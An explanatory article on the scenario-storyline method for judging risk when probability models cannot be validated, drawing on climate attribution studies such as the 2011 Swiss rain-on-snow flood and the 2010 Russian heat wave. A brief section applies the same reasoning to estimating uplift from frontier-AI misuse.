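# Scenario storylines for estimating risk when the underlying model is poorly validated

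## What a storyline is and where the method comes from

The storyline method is a way to reason about a risk when nobody has been able to check the model against the kind of event it predicts. People who prepare for rare disasters often have this problem. A flood engineer, for example, may need to know how likely a valley is to see a flood larger than any on record. A computer model will produce a figure, but there are no observations of such floods to compare it with. An analyst using the storyline method starts instead from an assumed set of large-scale conditions and works out step by step what would follow. Climate scientists developed the method in the 2010s for extreme weather that their models simulate badly. People now use similar reasoning for other dangers with little or no record, including the misuse of AI.

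The *Glossary* of the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, defines risk as the potential for adverse consequences. A numerical estimate of risk is usually the chance of some harm or the amount of harm to expect. A pathway is one sequence of causes that leads from a hazard to a harm. The estimate is the overall risk if it covers all conditions and every pathway, including omitted pathways, which no storyline in the analyst's set describes. A probability model assigns probabilities to a class of events, such as all floods above a certain height, from data, simulation or expert judgement. Validation means checking a model's outputs against outcomes that its builders did not use. Weather forecasters can do this daily, but for a flood that comes once in several centuries there may be at most one outcome to check.

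A storyline is a self-consistent account of how a past or possible event unfolds from stated conditions, with no prior probability assigned to the whole. *Storylines* (Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues, 2018), which climate scientists cite for the definition, defines it as a "physically self-consistent unfolding" of a past event, or of an event or longer development that could plausibly happen. The analyst concentrates on understanding the causes and judging whether each is plausible. The circumstances that the analyst takes as given are the fixed conditions. Often the analyst then changes one cause, the varied factor, and works through the account again under the same fixed conditions. Any resulting number is a conditional estimate, which holds only if the fixed conditions hold. For example, "If this storm came back in a warmer climate, it would drop a tenth more rain" is a conditional estimate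 of rainfall and does not include how often the storm comes.

### The Swiss flood of October 2011

Shepherd and colleagues explain the idea using a flood that struck the Swiss Alps on 10 October 2011. Rössler, Froidevaux and colleagues had reconstructed the flood in detail for one of the damaged valleys, the Lötschen Valley, in *Retrospective analysis of a nonforecasted rain-on-snow flood in the Alps* (2014).

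The month began warm and clear. On 7 October a cold front crossed the country and the temperature fell by 14 °C in a day. Snow fell until 9 October, down to about 1,500 metres above sea level. The following night a warm front arrived from the northwest, followed by an atmospheric river, a narrow band of very moist air stretching thousands of kilometres across the Atlantic. Within 24 hours the freezing level rose from 1,500 to 3,200 metres, so rain fell on fresh snow over most of the valley. An average of about 100 millimetres fell that day, and 160 millimetres fell near the northern crest in twelve hours. The warm air melted the snow, and so did condensation, because each gram of water vapour that condenses on snow releases enough heat to melt about seven grams of it. In the reconstruction, about 30% of the flood water came from the snow.

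Four small streams on the south-facing slope carried large amounts of debris to the valley floor. Mud and rock buried several hundred metres of the only road between the villages, and 200,000 cubic metres of debris ended up in a reservoir. Nobody was hurt, but the flood caused about 90 million Swiss francs of damage. The streams on the opposite slope hardly rose. Rössler and colleagues suspect that an eddy of air behind the northern ridge formed a low cloud there, which strengthened the rain and the melting on that side.

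The temperature rose unusually fast, although neither the cold nor the warmth was unusual for October. In 33 years of October data, a rise of 9 °C within 24 hours occurred only 12 times. The flow of moisture towards the Alps was among the strongest in the whole record. Without the sudden warmth and moisture, the snowfall would have done no harm.

The forecasters missed the flood, predicting that the nearby river Kander would rise but peak below the warning level. Afterwards Rössler and colleagues ran a standard hydrological model of the Lötschen Valley. Earlier work had tuned the model to the river flows of 2002 and validated it, with good scores, on those of 2003 to 2007. For the flood it gave a peak of 60 cubic metres per second at the lower gauge, which had recorded 123 by the time damage cut off its readings. Five years of validation had shown that the model worked in ordinary conditions,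 which was of little use for simulating this flood. The researchers could not correct the model and validate it afresh, because they had only one such flood. Instead they changed it a step at a time, with a physical reason for each change. One version came near the right peak in the main river for the wrong reasons. It spread the rain evenly over the valley, and so failed to reproduce which side streams had flooded.

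The same day's weather also gives some evidence about single causes. *The dual nature role of the snow cover in rain on snow* compares the flooded region with other parts of Switzerland that had similar rain. Where the snow was much thicker, it stored part of the rain, and the damage was smaller.

An analyst can turn this history into a storyline of a future flood by holding the sequence of fronts fixed and varying the temperature. In Shepherd and colleagues' sketch of the result, the same winds would push more moisture against the mountains in a warmer atmosphere. They also expect such events to become rarer in autumn and more frequent in winter. Frozen ground in winter would shed more water straight into the streams, but a colder snowpack would need more heat before it melted. They do not determine which of these two effects would be larger.

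### Why climate scientists turned to storylines

Climate scientists conventionally express uncertainty about the future climate as a probability drawn from an ensemble, a large collection of runs of global climate models. Shepherd and colleagues criticize this approach for several reasons. Many of the models share the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The observed record is too short to test long-range projections directly. And when models disagree about, for example, the path of storms, averaging them can give a muted result that no single model produces.

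However, the models are much better at some things than at others, and the storyline method relies on that. Climate scientists divide the effects of warming into thermodynamic ones, which concern heat and moisture, and dynamic ones, which concern the circulation (winds, storm tracks, and the position of high and low pressure). The thermodynamic effects are well understood. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree Celsius of warming (the Clausius–Clapeyron relation), and measurements over the oceans agree. Scientists have no accepted theory of how warming should change the circulation, observations show no clear signal yet, and the models disagree. Even a large change of circulation in one run of a model may look quite different in the next run. Heat and moisture also drive the winds, so researchers have to adopt a convention for separating thermodynamic effects from dynamic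 ones.

Trenberth, Fasullo and Shepherd (2015), in *Attribution of climate extreme events*, built their proposal on this contrast. They proposed taking the weather pattern behind an extreme event as given and asking how known changes in temperature, moisture and sea level altered its impact. One of their examples is Hurricane Sandy, which flooded parts of New York in October 2012. Forecasters at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts re-ran their forecasts from five days before landfall, replacing the observed sea surface temperatures with long-term averages that were 1 to 1.5 °C cooler along the coast. The storm's track changed little, but with the warmer, observed sea its winds were 3.6 metres per second stronger and it brought 35% more precipitation. These figures are conditional estimates of the effect of the warm sea. Trenberth and colleagues attribute perhaps a third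 to a half of the extra warmth to human activity, so the figures do not isolate the human contribution.

The 2015 paper does not use the word "storyline". Shepherd (2016) gave the approach that name in *A Common Framework for Approaches to Extreme Event Attribution* and contrasted it with a "risk-based" approach, which estimates how far climate change has altered the probability of a whole class of events. Shepherd likens the storyline approach to accident investigation, where several causes usually contribute and the investigator assesses each in the light of the others. Shepherd credits a 2013 study by Hoerling and colleagues of the 2011 Texas drought and heat wave as a pioneering example. Hoerling's group attributed most of the heat to natural variability, in particular a lack of rain linked to unusual temperatures in the Pacific, and about 0.7 °C, a fifth of the heat wave's magnitude,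 to human-caused warming. Shepherd concedes that the approach leaves out any change in how often the weather pattern itself occurs.

By 2018 researchers were using storylines for a range of purposes, which Shepherd and colleagues grouped into four reasons. One is to raise awareness of risk, since people act more readily on events they have lived through or can picture than on statistics. A 1995 report warned that a hurricane could flood New York's subway and singled out South Ferry station. A new station opened on the same site in 2009 at a cost of about $550 million, without substantial flood protection, and Hurricane Sandy flooded it. The warnings, which described flooding from particular imagined storms, still had some effect. Just before Sandy, the transit authority removed signal equipment from tunnels that were likely to flood, and most of the subway was running again within a week,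 when it might have taken a month. This is mixed support for the claim about awareness, because these storyline-like studies changed the city's last-minute preparations but had little effect on what it built.

Storylines can also strengthen decisions, because planners can start from the point where their own system would fail and reason backwards. This helps most with compound events, such as a river flood that coincides with a storm surge, where a statistical treatment needs long records of the two occurring together. In the Upper Colorado basin, water managers and researchers tested a supply system against three regional climate simulations. For the "hotter and drier" simulation, they added possible effects of that climate, such as wildfires and beetle damage in the forests.

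Another reason to use storylines is to partition uncertainty, which follows from the difference between thermodynamics and dynamics. Once researchers fix the large-scale circulation, they can use detailed regional models for the part that those models simulate well. They can also compare several possible circulations. For winter storms in central Europe and winter drying around the Mediterranean, the difference between the most extreme circulation storylines was as large as the effect of several degrees of global warming, and averaging over the models would have hidden it.

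Shepherd and colleagues' remaining reason is to explore the boundaries of plausibility, meaning outcomes that could happen but are missing from the model runs because the models lack the physics or there are too few runs. They cite the eddy in the Lötschen Valley as an example and attribute the missed forecast to it. Rössler and colleagues, who proposed the eddy, were more cautious. They had no proof that it formed, and they found that the forecast data were too low for both temperature and rain.

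Storyline methods have since diversified. In *Varieties of approaches to constructing physical climate storylines*, Baldissera Pacchetti, Coulter and colleagues describe a group of related methods that differ in the length of the causal chain, the evidence researchers accept, and how value judgements enter.

### Forecasts, worst cases and scenarios

A storyline explains only how an event could happen, whereas a forecast states what will happen or how probable it is. An error in the causal steps would refute a storyline about a flood like the one in 2011, but the absence of such a flood over the next fifty years would not.

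A storyline need not be a worst case. The Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection defines three storylines, ranked by severity, for each peril it prepares for, and the Colorado storylines stayed within the range of existing model runs. Even the 2011 flood was probably not the worst its conditions allowed. Some snow remained at the end, the soils had filled with water, and Rössler and colleagues' models suggest that an even higher flood was possible.

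Emissions scenarios are easy to confuse with storylines because neither comes with probabilities. The IPCC defines an emissions scenario as a plausible representation of how emissions of greenhouse gases and similar substances will develop, which depends on uncertain human choices. A physical storyline starts from given emissions, or a given amount of warming, and describes what the weather could do. The terms also overlap, since the IPCC glossary defines a "scenario storyline" as the written description of a scenario.

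Storylines most closely resemble the planning scenarios of Herman Kahn, the American strategist who founded the Hudson Institute. Kahn (1967), in *The Use of Scenarios*, described scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events that could plausibly lead to some situation, such as a war. He denied that they were predictions and recommended them as artificial case histories where real cases are few. Storylines share all of these features. Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, recounts that in the 1970s the business planners Ian Wilson at General Electric and Pierre Wack at Royal Dutch Shell redefined a scenario as an alternative future state, whatever the steps that led to it. Storylines are closer to Kahn's original meaning because they focus on the steps. But Kahn's scenarios depend on decisions, so their plausibility depends on how analysts expect decision-makers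 to behave. Kahn thought plausibility a weak guide and advised planners not to keep to the most plausible behaviour, because real history often looks implausible. Climate scientists have a firmer basis for judging plausibility because they can check a step, such as the melting of snow under warm rain, by calculation.

### Misuse of AI

The lack of a record is more severe for AI misuse. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and an attacker with access to one might cause a catastrophe, for instance through a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Uplift is the change that this access makes to the attacker's chance of success, or to the expected harm. There are no past catastrophes of this kind to validate a probability model against. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts,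 divides the work into mapping the causal pathways from hazard to harm and estimating the likelihood and severity of each. It lists validation among the unsolved problems, and adds that nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify in advance how their systems may fail, which nobody can yet do for general-purpose AI. Data are scarce even for ordinary cyberattacks. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), many organisations do not disclose their breaches, and attackers adapt to new defences, so models built on past attacks soon go out of date. A storyline of AI misuse can hold the attacker's aims and resources fixed and vary access to the frontier model. Such a storyline has as much in common with Kahn's crises as with the Swiss flood, because the attacker chooses what to do at each stage, and no equivalent of the Clausius–Clapeyron relation constrains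 the choice.

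## When a storyline is a better tool than a probability model

Analysts use storylines when they cannot rely on a probability model, so they first need a way to judge how reliable the model is. Its builders may have validated it thoroughly for common events but not at all for rare ones, yet its results look equally precise for both.

### Tests of validation

The most direct way to test a model is to compare its predictions with past outcomes of the same kind. Success is stronger evidence when the modellers did not use those outcomes to fit the model, because a model with enough adjustable parameters can match almost any record. When there are few past outcomes, analysts can check whether independently built models give similar answers, or test parts of a model separately, such as its equations for melting snow. Both checks provide weaker evidence, because models can share a mistake and modellers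 can combine sound parts incorrectly.

Flood insurance does well on these tests for ordinary floods. Insurers have long flood records, can pool data from many places, and every year see outcomes that the modellers had not seen. If a model is right about the once-in-a-century flood, about ten of every thousand insured valleys should have one in an average year, so a bad model should soon show up in the claims. This check is weaker when one storm floods many neighbouring valleys at once, and it does not extend to rare extremes such as the Lötschen Valley flood.

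Regional climate models are validated well enough for heat and moisture but not for circulation. Since 2015, changes in circulation have begun to emerge in observations, and Feser and Shepherd (2025), in *The concept of spectrally nudged storylines for extreme event attribution*, report that these changes very often lie outside the range the models predicted, even after allowing for natural variability. The models also have trouble simulating blocks, high-pressure systems that stay in place for weeks and cause many of Europe's heat waves. Choosing the models that best reproduce today's weather may not help, because a model can simulate present extremes well and still get their response to warming wrong.

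Models of AI misuse cannot be checked directly against real outcomes, because the catastrophes they describe have not happened. Jackson and colleagues point out that waiting for those catastrophes would defeat the purpose of the models, which is to help prevent them. Near misses might serve instead, but nobody has documented them well. Even for ordinary cyberattacks, sources differ so widely about the damage that analysts struggle to test a model on past years, and the records rarely show whether the attacker used AI. As attackers adopt AI in ways outsiders cannot see, it also becomes harder to find attacks made without it to use as a baseline.

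Jackson and colleagues report on a workshop that produced some ideas for partial validation. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst varies an input across its plausible range. If the result hardly changes, an error in that input matters little. The analyst can also check whether the same inputs matter most when different experts supply the estimates. Both checks test only whether the model is stable, so a model can pass them and still be wrong.

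Uplift studies provide evidence from outside the risk model. Experimenters give novices access to an AI model and measure how much it improves their performance on a task such as a hacking challenge. If the analyst compares the measured gain with the risk model's estimate before feeding the data into the risk model, the comparison tests the risk model on unseen cases. However, it covers only part of an attack. Most current risk models also treat their inputs as independent, although an AI model that is good at one stage of an attack is likely to be good at others. An analyst could therefore test every stage and still get the probability of the whole attack wrong.

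Jackson and colleagues also recommend comparing several models, and cite weather forecasting, where researchers weight each model by its predictive skill. Forecasters can measure that skill every day, but nobody can yet measure it for models of AI catastrophe. Agreement between models would also mean little if they drew on the same benchmarks and the same few experts. Comparing models is more useful for ranking defences, because two models may give very different figures for annual damage and still agree about which defence would reduce it most.

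### Very small probabilities

Even a model that has passed many tests can mislead when its answer is very small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the observation that experts who calculate a probability are really giving the probability on the assumption that their argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

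P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The expert's report gives only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a million, the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk if it is flawed is one in 100. The possibility that the argument is sound then contributes just under one in a million to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes ten in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, more than nine-tenths of it from the possibility of a mistake. Refining the model would barely change the total, which would still be about ten in a million even if the model's estimate fell to one in a billion. The guess about the flawed case matters much more. If the risk there were one in 10,000 instead of one in 100, the total would be only 1.1 in a million.

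A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw is probably too low for most arguments. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every paper received the scrutiny given to those in top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws should be higher. People also make simple arithmetic errors, even when a mistake can kill. About 1 to 2% of drug administrations in hospitals involve a dose error. Ord and colleagues therefore divide the soundness of an argument into the adequacy of its theory, the adequacy of its model, and the correctness of its calculation. If each had a one in 1,000 chance of failing, the argument would have about a three in 1,000 chance of failing, and the total in the example would rise to about 31 in a million.

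Ord and colleagues accept that, for moderate probabilities, a flaw in the argument could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. But when an estimate is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. They also address the objection that the problem never goes away because no argument is certain. They reply that a second, independent argument for the same conclusion reduces the chance that both are flawed, and that the remaining risk may be small enough to accept.

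The argument therefore applies mainly to extreme claims. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal analysis, recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in response to fears that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. A number that small can only be conditional on the physics being right. By contrast, a possible model flaw matters little to a flood insurer whose model gives a 1% annual chance of flooding. If the model has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of flooding in that case is 10%, the total is 1.009%.

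A probability model's estimate leaves out the risk if the model itself is flawed, which is a reason to distrust tiny estimates. Storylines can contain mistakes too, but an analyst who uses one to work through what would happen if a central assumption failed has at least some basis for estimating that risk.

### The Russian heat wave of 2010

The two methods can also give different answers about the same event without either being wrong. In the summer of 2010, an atmospheric block over western Russia caused a heat wave that killed about 50,000 people and destroyed a quarter of the crop. The following year, two groups published seemingly opposite conclusions. Dole and colleagues described the heat wave as "mainly natural in origin", while Rahmstorf and Coumou estimated an 80% probability that the July record would not have occurred without the warming since 1980.

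*Reconciling two approaches to attribution of the 2010 Russian heat wave* (2012) showed that both could be right. Otto, Massey and colleagues used volunteers' computers to run an atmospheric model about 1,600 times for the 1960s and 1,200 times for the 2000s. A heat wave as severe as that of 2010 occurred once in 99 years in the 1960s climate and once in 33 years in the 2000s climate, so it had become three times as likely. July 2010 was about 5 °C hotter than an average July in the 1960s, but warming accounted for only about 1 °C of this.

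A simplified calculation shows how 1 °C of warming can triple a probability. Suppose July temperatures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.24 °C. A July at least 5.2 °C above average then occurs about once in 99 years. If the curve moves up by 1 °C, the same temperature is only 4.2 °C above the new average and is reached about once in 33 years. Most of the 5.2 °C is still natural variability, but two in three of the Julys that now reach that temperature would not have done so before.

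The estimate of once in 33 years is less reliable than the tripling in frequency. The model was 3 °C too hot in this region, and Otto and colleagues called the estimate only illustrative, because it depends on how they corrected this error. When they analysed temperature records instead, they found a similar increase, by a factor of three to four, but estimated such a July would occur about once in 250 years.

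The storyline study, *A methodology for attributing the role of climate change in extreme events* (van Garderen, Feser and Shepherd, 2021), used spectral nudging to make a climate model reproduce the actual weather. This technique keeps pulling the model's large-scale winds towards the observed ones. The study nudged only the winds well above the ground, and left temperature and moisture free to respond. It simulated the summer three times as it was, and three times with cooler seas and the greenhouse gas levels of 1890. The block formed in every run. In early August the region was 10 °C hotter than the average for 1985 to 2015, and human influence accounted for 2 °C of this. South of Moscow it accounted for as much as 4 °C.

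Van Garderen and colleagues also simulated the European heat wave of 2003, where human influence added only about 0.6 °C, roughly the same as the model's average global warming. They suspect that the Russian block cut the region off from the sea's moderating influence, but they have not confirmed this. An analyst who grouped the two heat waves together would have missed the difference in human influence.

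Both studies of the Russian heat wave attribute about a fifth of the excess heat to human influence, but this agreement is partly luck. Otto and colleagues compared the July average with the 1960s, while van Garderen and colleagues compared an August peak with a recent average and removed more than a century of warming. The studies also address different questions, because the storyline study estimates the extra heat given that the block occurred and leaves out whether warming has made such blocks more or less common. If warming had made them rarer, the 2 °C estimate would still hold, but the heat wave would have become less likely than the extra heat alone suggests. Otto and colleagues' model could in principle capture such a change, but changes in blocking are what climate models simulate least reliably.

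The September 2013 flood in Boulder, Colorado, produced a similar disagreement. Trenberth and colleagues concluded that unusually warm seas, partly due to human activity, had contributed to it. Hoerling and colleagues used a probabilistic approach and found that such heavy September rain had probably become less likely. Bobadilla argues in *Beyond Factivity* that these findings are consistent, since climate change can make one flood worse without making floods of that kind more frequent.

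### False positives and false negatives

Scientists who accept that the methods answer different questions may still disagree about which mistakes matter more. In this field, a false positive (Type I error) means blaming climate change for something it did not affect, and a false negative (Type II error) means missing a real effect. Probabilistic studies usually assume that climate change had no effect unless there is strong evidence that it did. Because changes in circulation are so uncertain, the evidence is often too weak, and readers may take "no effect detected" to mean that there was none. Storyline studies start from the known effects of warming, so they are less likely to miss a real effect.

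Many climate scientists objected to the storyline approach. In 2011 Myles Allen, a co-author of the study by Otto and colleagues, said an early version by Trenberth confirmed his "worst fears" because it seemed to find a reason to blame every event on climate change. Peter Stott, also a leading figure in probabilistic attribution, said that scientists would be failing society if they did not consider circulation as well as heat and moisture. He and his colleagues also warned that a method that considers only heat and moisture will always find a human influence, and so could overstate it.

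Lloyd and Oreskes (2018), in *Climate Change Attribution*, argue that neither approach is right or wrong in an absolute sense, because which kind of error worries society more may depend on the context. For example, a town wastes money if it strengthens its flood defences unnecessarily, but people may die if it wrongly leaves them alone. This argument seems right, but it does not establish how often each method leads to each error.

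The dispute has also reached the courts in *Juliana v. United States*, in which 21 young people sued the US government over climate change. Trenberth testified for them and used the storyline approach to link warming to harms such as thawing permafrost and wildfires around one plaintiff's home in Alaska. The government's expert, John Weyant, objected that Trenberth had not separated the effect of warming from local factors. Lloyd and Shepherd (2021), in *Climate change attribution and legal contexts*, reply that Weyant was in effect demanding a fully quantified chain of models from the global climate down to the individual injury, which the IPCC does not require and almost no published attribution study could provide. Their reply is stronger for the permafrost than for the fires. Thawing follows closely from regional warming, but a fire also depends on ignition, wind and forest management,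 and the IPCC had only medium confidence in the general link between warming and wildfire. The court dismissed the case for unrelated reasons, so the question remains untested.

A storyline that holds circulation fixed will overstate the human contribution, as Stott warns, only when changes in circulation would have made the event milder or rarer. Simulations of the 2013 German flood suggest that this can happen. In other cases, circulation has changed in ways that make extremes worse, and such a storyline will understate the human contribution.

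Probabilistic studies often define the event in a way that leaves out the circulation too. Stott and colleagues defined the European heat wave of 2003 by the average temperature from June to August. For the drought and heat of 2018, World Weather Attribution, a group that analyses extreme weather soon after it happens, used the highest average temperature over three days. Neither definition includes the persistent blocks that caused the events. In climate models, European summer temperatures rise consistently, while summer blocks become slightly rarer on average. Hot summers could therefore become more common even if the combination of heat and blocking does not. Readers who apply a result about temperature to the whole event may overestimate the role of climate change.

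Even a probabilistic study that includes changes in circulation may get most of its result from heat and moisture. Kreienkamp and colleagues estimated that climate change had made the rainfall behind the July 2021 floods in Germany and Belgium between 1.2 and 9 times more likely. Models give conflicting results on whether the slow-moving storms that bring such rain will become more common, so the increase probably reflects heavier rain within each storm. Someone who rejects storylines for ignoring changes in circulation should therefore check how much the probabilistic estimate depends on them.

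### Choosing a method, or using both

A probability model is the better choice when it has been validated for the kind of event in question and the decision depends on how often such events happen. An insurer cannot set a premium from a storyline, because the premium depends on the frequency of claims. An engineer designing a dam to withstand the thousand-year flood also needs at least a rough probability.

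Storylines work better than probability models when analysts can hold the poorly validated part of a problem fixed and understand the rest well. The Russian heat wave fits, because van Garderen and colleagues could impose the atmospheric block and rely on the model to simulate the heat. AI misuse fits less well, because even with the attacker's aims and resources fixed, nobody has a well-tested theory of how much access to a frontier model would help. A storyline still makes the assumptions visible and shows which steps an uplift study should test.

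Neither method can yet show that the overall risk from AI misuse is below a given level. According to Jackson and colleagues, many current risk models may give only a lower bound, because they cover only some of the possible scenarios. A set of storylines has the same limitation. A lower bound may be enough to decide which defences to build first, but a regulator who wants to enforce a safety threshold needs an upper bound.

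Using both methods makes sense when people want to know how an event would change and how unusual it is. Feser and colleagues did this for the European heat wave of 2022. With nudged storylines, they found that climate change had added 1.25 °C on average and up to 5.7 °C locally. They compared the summer with a 2,000-year climate simulation and found that it was among the most extreme of that period. Computing time can also be a reason to divide the work between the two methods. Global models detailed enough to simulate individual rainstorms take too long to run the thousands of times that a probabilistic study needs, but researchers can run them for a few storylines.

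Researchers can also combine the methods. Lloyd (2022) describes one combination, "robust event attribution", as tending to produce both false positives and false negatives, and suggests that these tend to balance out. That would help someone who needs an accurate average over many events, but it would be less useful to a court or a town concerned with a single flood, because errors about other events can't offset an error about that one.

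## Choosing what to hold fixed and what to vary

A storyline should hold fixed whatever the model predicts badly, as long as the question can take it as given, and vary a factor whose effect researchers understand well. For example, researchers could hold fixed the atmospheric block behind the Russian heat wave to ask how much hotter warming had made that summer, but not to ask whether such summers will become more common.

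The analyst also has to check that changing the varied factor would not alter the fixed conditions, because the storyline misses any part of the effect that passes through them. Feser and Shepherd give an example from ozone research. To find out how much ozone loss chlorine and similar elements had caused, an earlier team led by Shepherd kept a model's winds close to the observed ones and assumed that the ozone loss had not altered them. That assumption is reasonable for most of the world but not around the Antarctic ozone hole.

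### Keeping a climate model to the observed weather

Weather is chaotic, so two runs of a climate model that start almost identically soon produce different weather. If researchers ran a model once with today's seas and once with cooler ones, they could not tell how much of the difference came from the seas rather than chance. Spectral nudging solves this by steering both runs towards the same observed weather. Regional climate modellers had used the technique since about 2000, and Feser and Shepherd began to combine it with storylines at a workshop on storms in 2017.

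The method adds a term to the model's equations for the wind:

rate of change of X = F + G × (X_observed − X)

Here X is a measure of the large-scale wind (how fast the air is rotating or spreading out), F is the change that the model's own equations produce, and G is the strength of the nudging. The correction grows as the model drifts further from the observed wind. Van Garderen and colleagues apply the nudging only to wind patterns with a wavelength of about 2,000 kilometres or more, at altitudes above roughly 2.5 kilometres.

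If the nudging is too strong, it suppresses local processes, and if it is too weak, the simulated weather drifts from its target. Van Garderen and colleagues therefore looked for the weakest nudging that still worked. They tested nudging that would shrink a deviation to about 37% of its size in 50 minutes, 5 hours, 10 hours or 20 hours. European temperatures for November 2013 were almost the same with 50 minutes and 5 hours, but began to drift at 10 hours and drifted further at 20.

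To create the world without climate change, they lowered the greenhouse gases and cooled the sea:

cooler sea = observed sea − (simulated recent sea − simulated pre-industrial sea)

This removes the estimated warming but keeps the other features of the year, such as an El Niño in the Pacific. Land use, volcanic activity, sea ice and aerosols (fine particles in the air) were also the same in both worlds. Van Garderen and colleagues left the sea ice unchanged for technical reasons, so their estimates omit any effect of melting ice on the heat.

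Feser, van Garderen and Hansen (2024), in *The summer heatwave 2022 over Western Europe*, used this method to simulate the summer of 2022 in the pre-industrial climate, the present climate, and one 2 °C warmer than the pre-industrial. The present-day runs closely followed the day-to-day changes in observed temperatures, though they did not match the temperatures exactly. Subtracting one run from another removes errors that are the same in both, but not errors in how the model responds to warming. Their estimate of the largest local effect of climate change, 5.7 °C, is less reliable than the average of 1.25 °C, because nudging leaves small-scale weather free and the largest of many local differences is likely to come from a place where chance added to the warming.

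Leaving the rest of the model free can reveal effects the analyst did not anticipate. Feser and Shepherd describe a storyline study of the 2011–12 drought in southeastern South America. Warming increased summer evaporation, but it also increased winter rainfall, which more than made up for the loss, even in a world 2 °C warmer. An analyst who had fixed the winter rainfall would have concluded that warming made the drought worse.

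Researchers can also fix the weather only at the start of a run, as the forecasters did when they re-ran Hurricane Sandy with a cooler sea. This works for a few days to a week. After that the runs diverge, and the weather is no longer fixed.

### How a fixed condition changes the answer

*Reconciling Risk-Based and Storyline Attribution with Bayes Theorem* (Buschow, Friederichs and Hense, 2024) derives a simple relation between results with and without fixed conditions. Let E be the event, such as a heat wave, and C the conditions, such as an atmospheric block. The probability ratio, PR(E), is the event's probability in the world with climate change divided by its probability in the world without it. The conditional ratio, PR(E | C), is the same ratio calculated only from cases in which C occurs.

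In either world, the probability of E given C is the probability of both together divided by the probability of C:

P(E | C) = P(E and C) / P(C)

Dividing this equation for the world with climate change by the same equation for the world without it gives

PR(E | C) = PR(E and C) / PR(C).

Suppose that warming halves the frequency of blocks, from 20% of summers to 10%, and raises the chance of a heat wave during a block from 10% to 40%, so the conditional ratio is 4. Blocks and heat waves now occur together in 4% of summers instead of 2%, so the joint ratio is only 2. A storyline that fixes the block includes the fourfold increase but not the halving. If warming had left the frequency of blocks unchanged, PR(C) would be 1 and the two ratios would be equal.

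Buschow and colleagues explore the relation with a model of two variables, the event and the condition. Each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and without climate change each has an average of 0. Climate change raises the average of the event variable by 2, and the observed event is also at 2. The ratio then compares how likely this exact value is in the two worlds. For two bell curves of equal width, it is

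ratio = exp[(a² − b²) / 2s²],

where a is the distance of the event from the average without climate change, b is its distance from the average with climate change, and s is the standard deviation.

If the condition is uncorrelated with the event, fixing it makes no difference. The event is 2 units from the average in one world and exactly at the average in the other, so the ratio is e², or about 7.4. If the correlation is 0.8, fixing the condition removes 64% of the variance and reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.6. The ratio then depends on whether climate change also shifts the condition. In the table below, the condition is fixed at its average or, if climate change shifts it, halfway between its averages in the two worlds.

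| Correlation | Effect of climate change on the condition | Event average without climate change | Event average with climate change | Standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 2 | 1 | 7.4 |
| 0.8 | none | 0 | 2 | 0.6 | 259 |
| 0.8 | raises it by 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 3.0 |

Climate change still raises the average by 2 in the row with the ratio of 259. The ratio is larger because fixing the condition removes much of the natural variability, which makes the same effect easier to see. In the last row, most of the effect disappears because the condition is 1 above its old average and 1 below its new one. Given the correlation, this raises the expected event by 0.8 in the old climate and lowers it by 0.8 in the new one, leaving only 0.4 of the original difference of 2.

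If the condition were instead at its new average of 2, the conditional ratio would be only 1.25. But the condition would be 7.4 times as likely as before, so the event and condition together would be about 9.2 times as likely (1.25 × 7.4). Reporting only the 1.25 would leave out most of the change.

A condition of this kind is a mediator, meaning that the cause changes it and it then changes the outcome. For example, warming might make July hotter and dry the soil, and dry soil might make August hotter. Estimating the effect of warming on August with the July weather held fixed misses that part of the effect. In the 2024 paper, Buschow and colleagues call a condition that the cause does not change a moderator. *On the role of moderator and mediator variables in conditional event attribution* (2026), by the same group, uses "covariate" for such a condition and "moderator" for one that alters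 the strength of the effect. The season is a moderator in this newer sense if warming raises summer temperatures more than winter ones. In one of their examples, the cause raises the average outcome by 2. When the condition is fixed at a value of 1, the difference between the two worlds stays at 2 for the covariate, falls to 1 for the mediator and rises to 3 for the moderator.

The 2026 paper also applies the idea to the summers of 2006 and 2007 in central Europe. Both were about 1.5 °C warmer than the 1961–1990 average, and the ratio without fixed conditions was about 10 for both. But 2006 had ten more days of blocking than usual, while blocking in 2007 was close to normal. When Buschow and colleagues fixed the blocking, spring rainfall and spring sea temperature, the ratio fell to about 1 for 2006 and rose to about 100 for 2007.

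The ratio of 1 does not show that warming had no effect in 2006. The two-variable model also gives a ratio of 1 when a condition that climate change does not affect has a value of 1.25. The expected event is then 1 without climate change and 3 with it, so an event at 2 is equally likely in both worlds, although climate change adds 2. An event of *at least* 2 is about 20 times more likely with climate change. The Russian study by Otto and colleagues used this second kind of ratio, and readers who compare studies need to check which kind each one reports.

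Selecting cases in which a condition occurred can also give a different result from imposing the condition. Buschow and colleagues selected cases statistically, and they note that their results cannot show whether a warm sea in spring causes a hot summer or only tends to precede one. If it only precedes one, selecting cases with a warm sea would still change the estimate of summer heat, but imposing a warm sea in a climate model would not. Spectral nudging imposes the weather, so it can help determine whether a condition is a cause.

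### Adding probabilities to a storyline

Nudged storylines have the narrowest conditions of the methods Buschow and colleagues compare, because every run has to follow the weather of a single event. A few runs are enough to estimate a change in temperature but too few to estimate a probability. Two groups found ways around this limitation in 2026.

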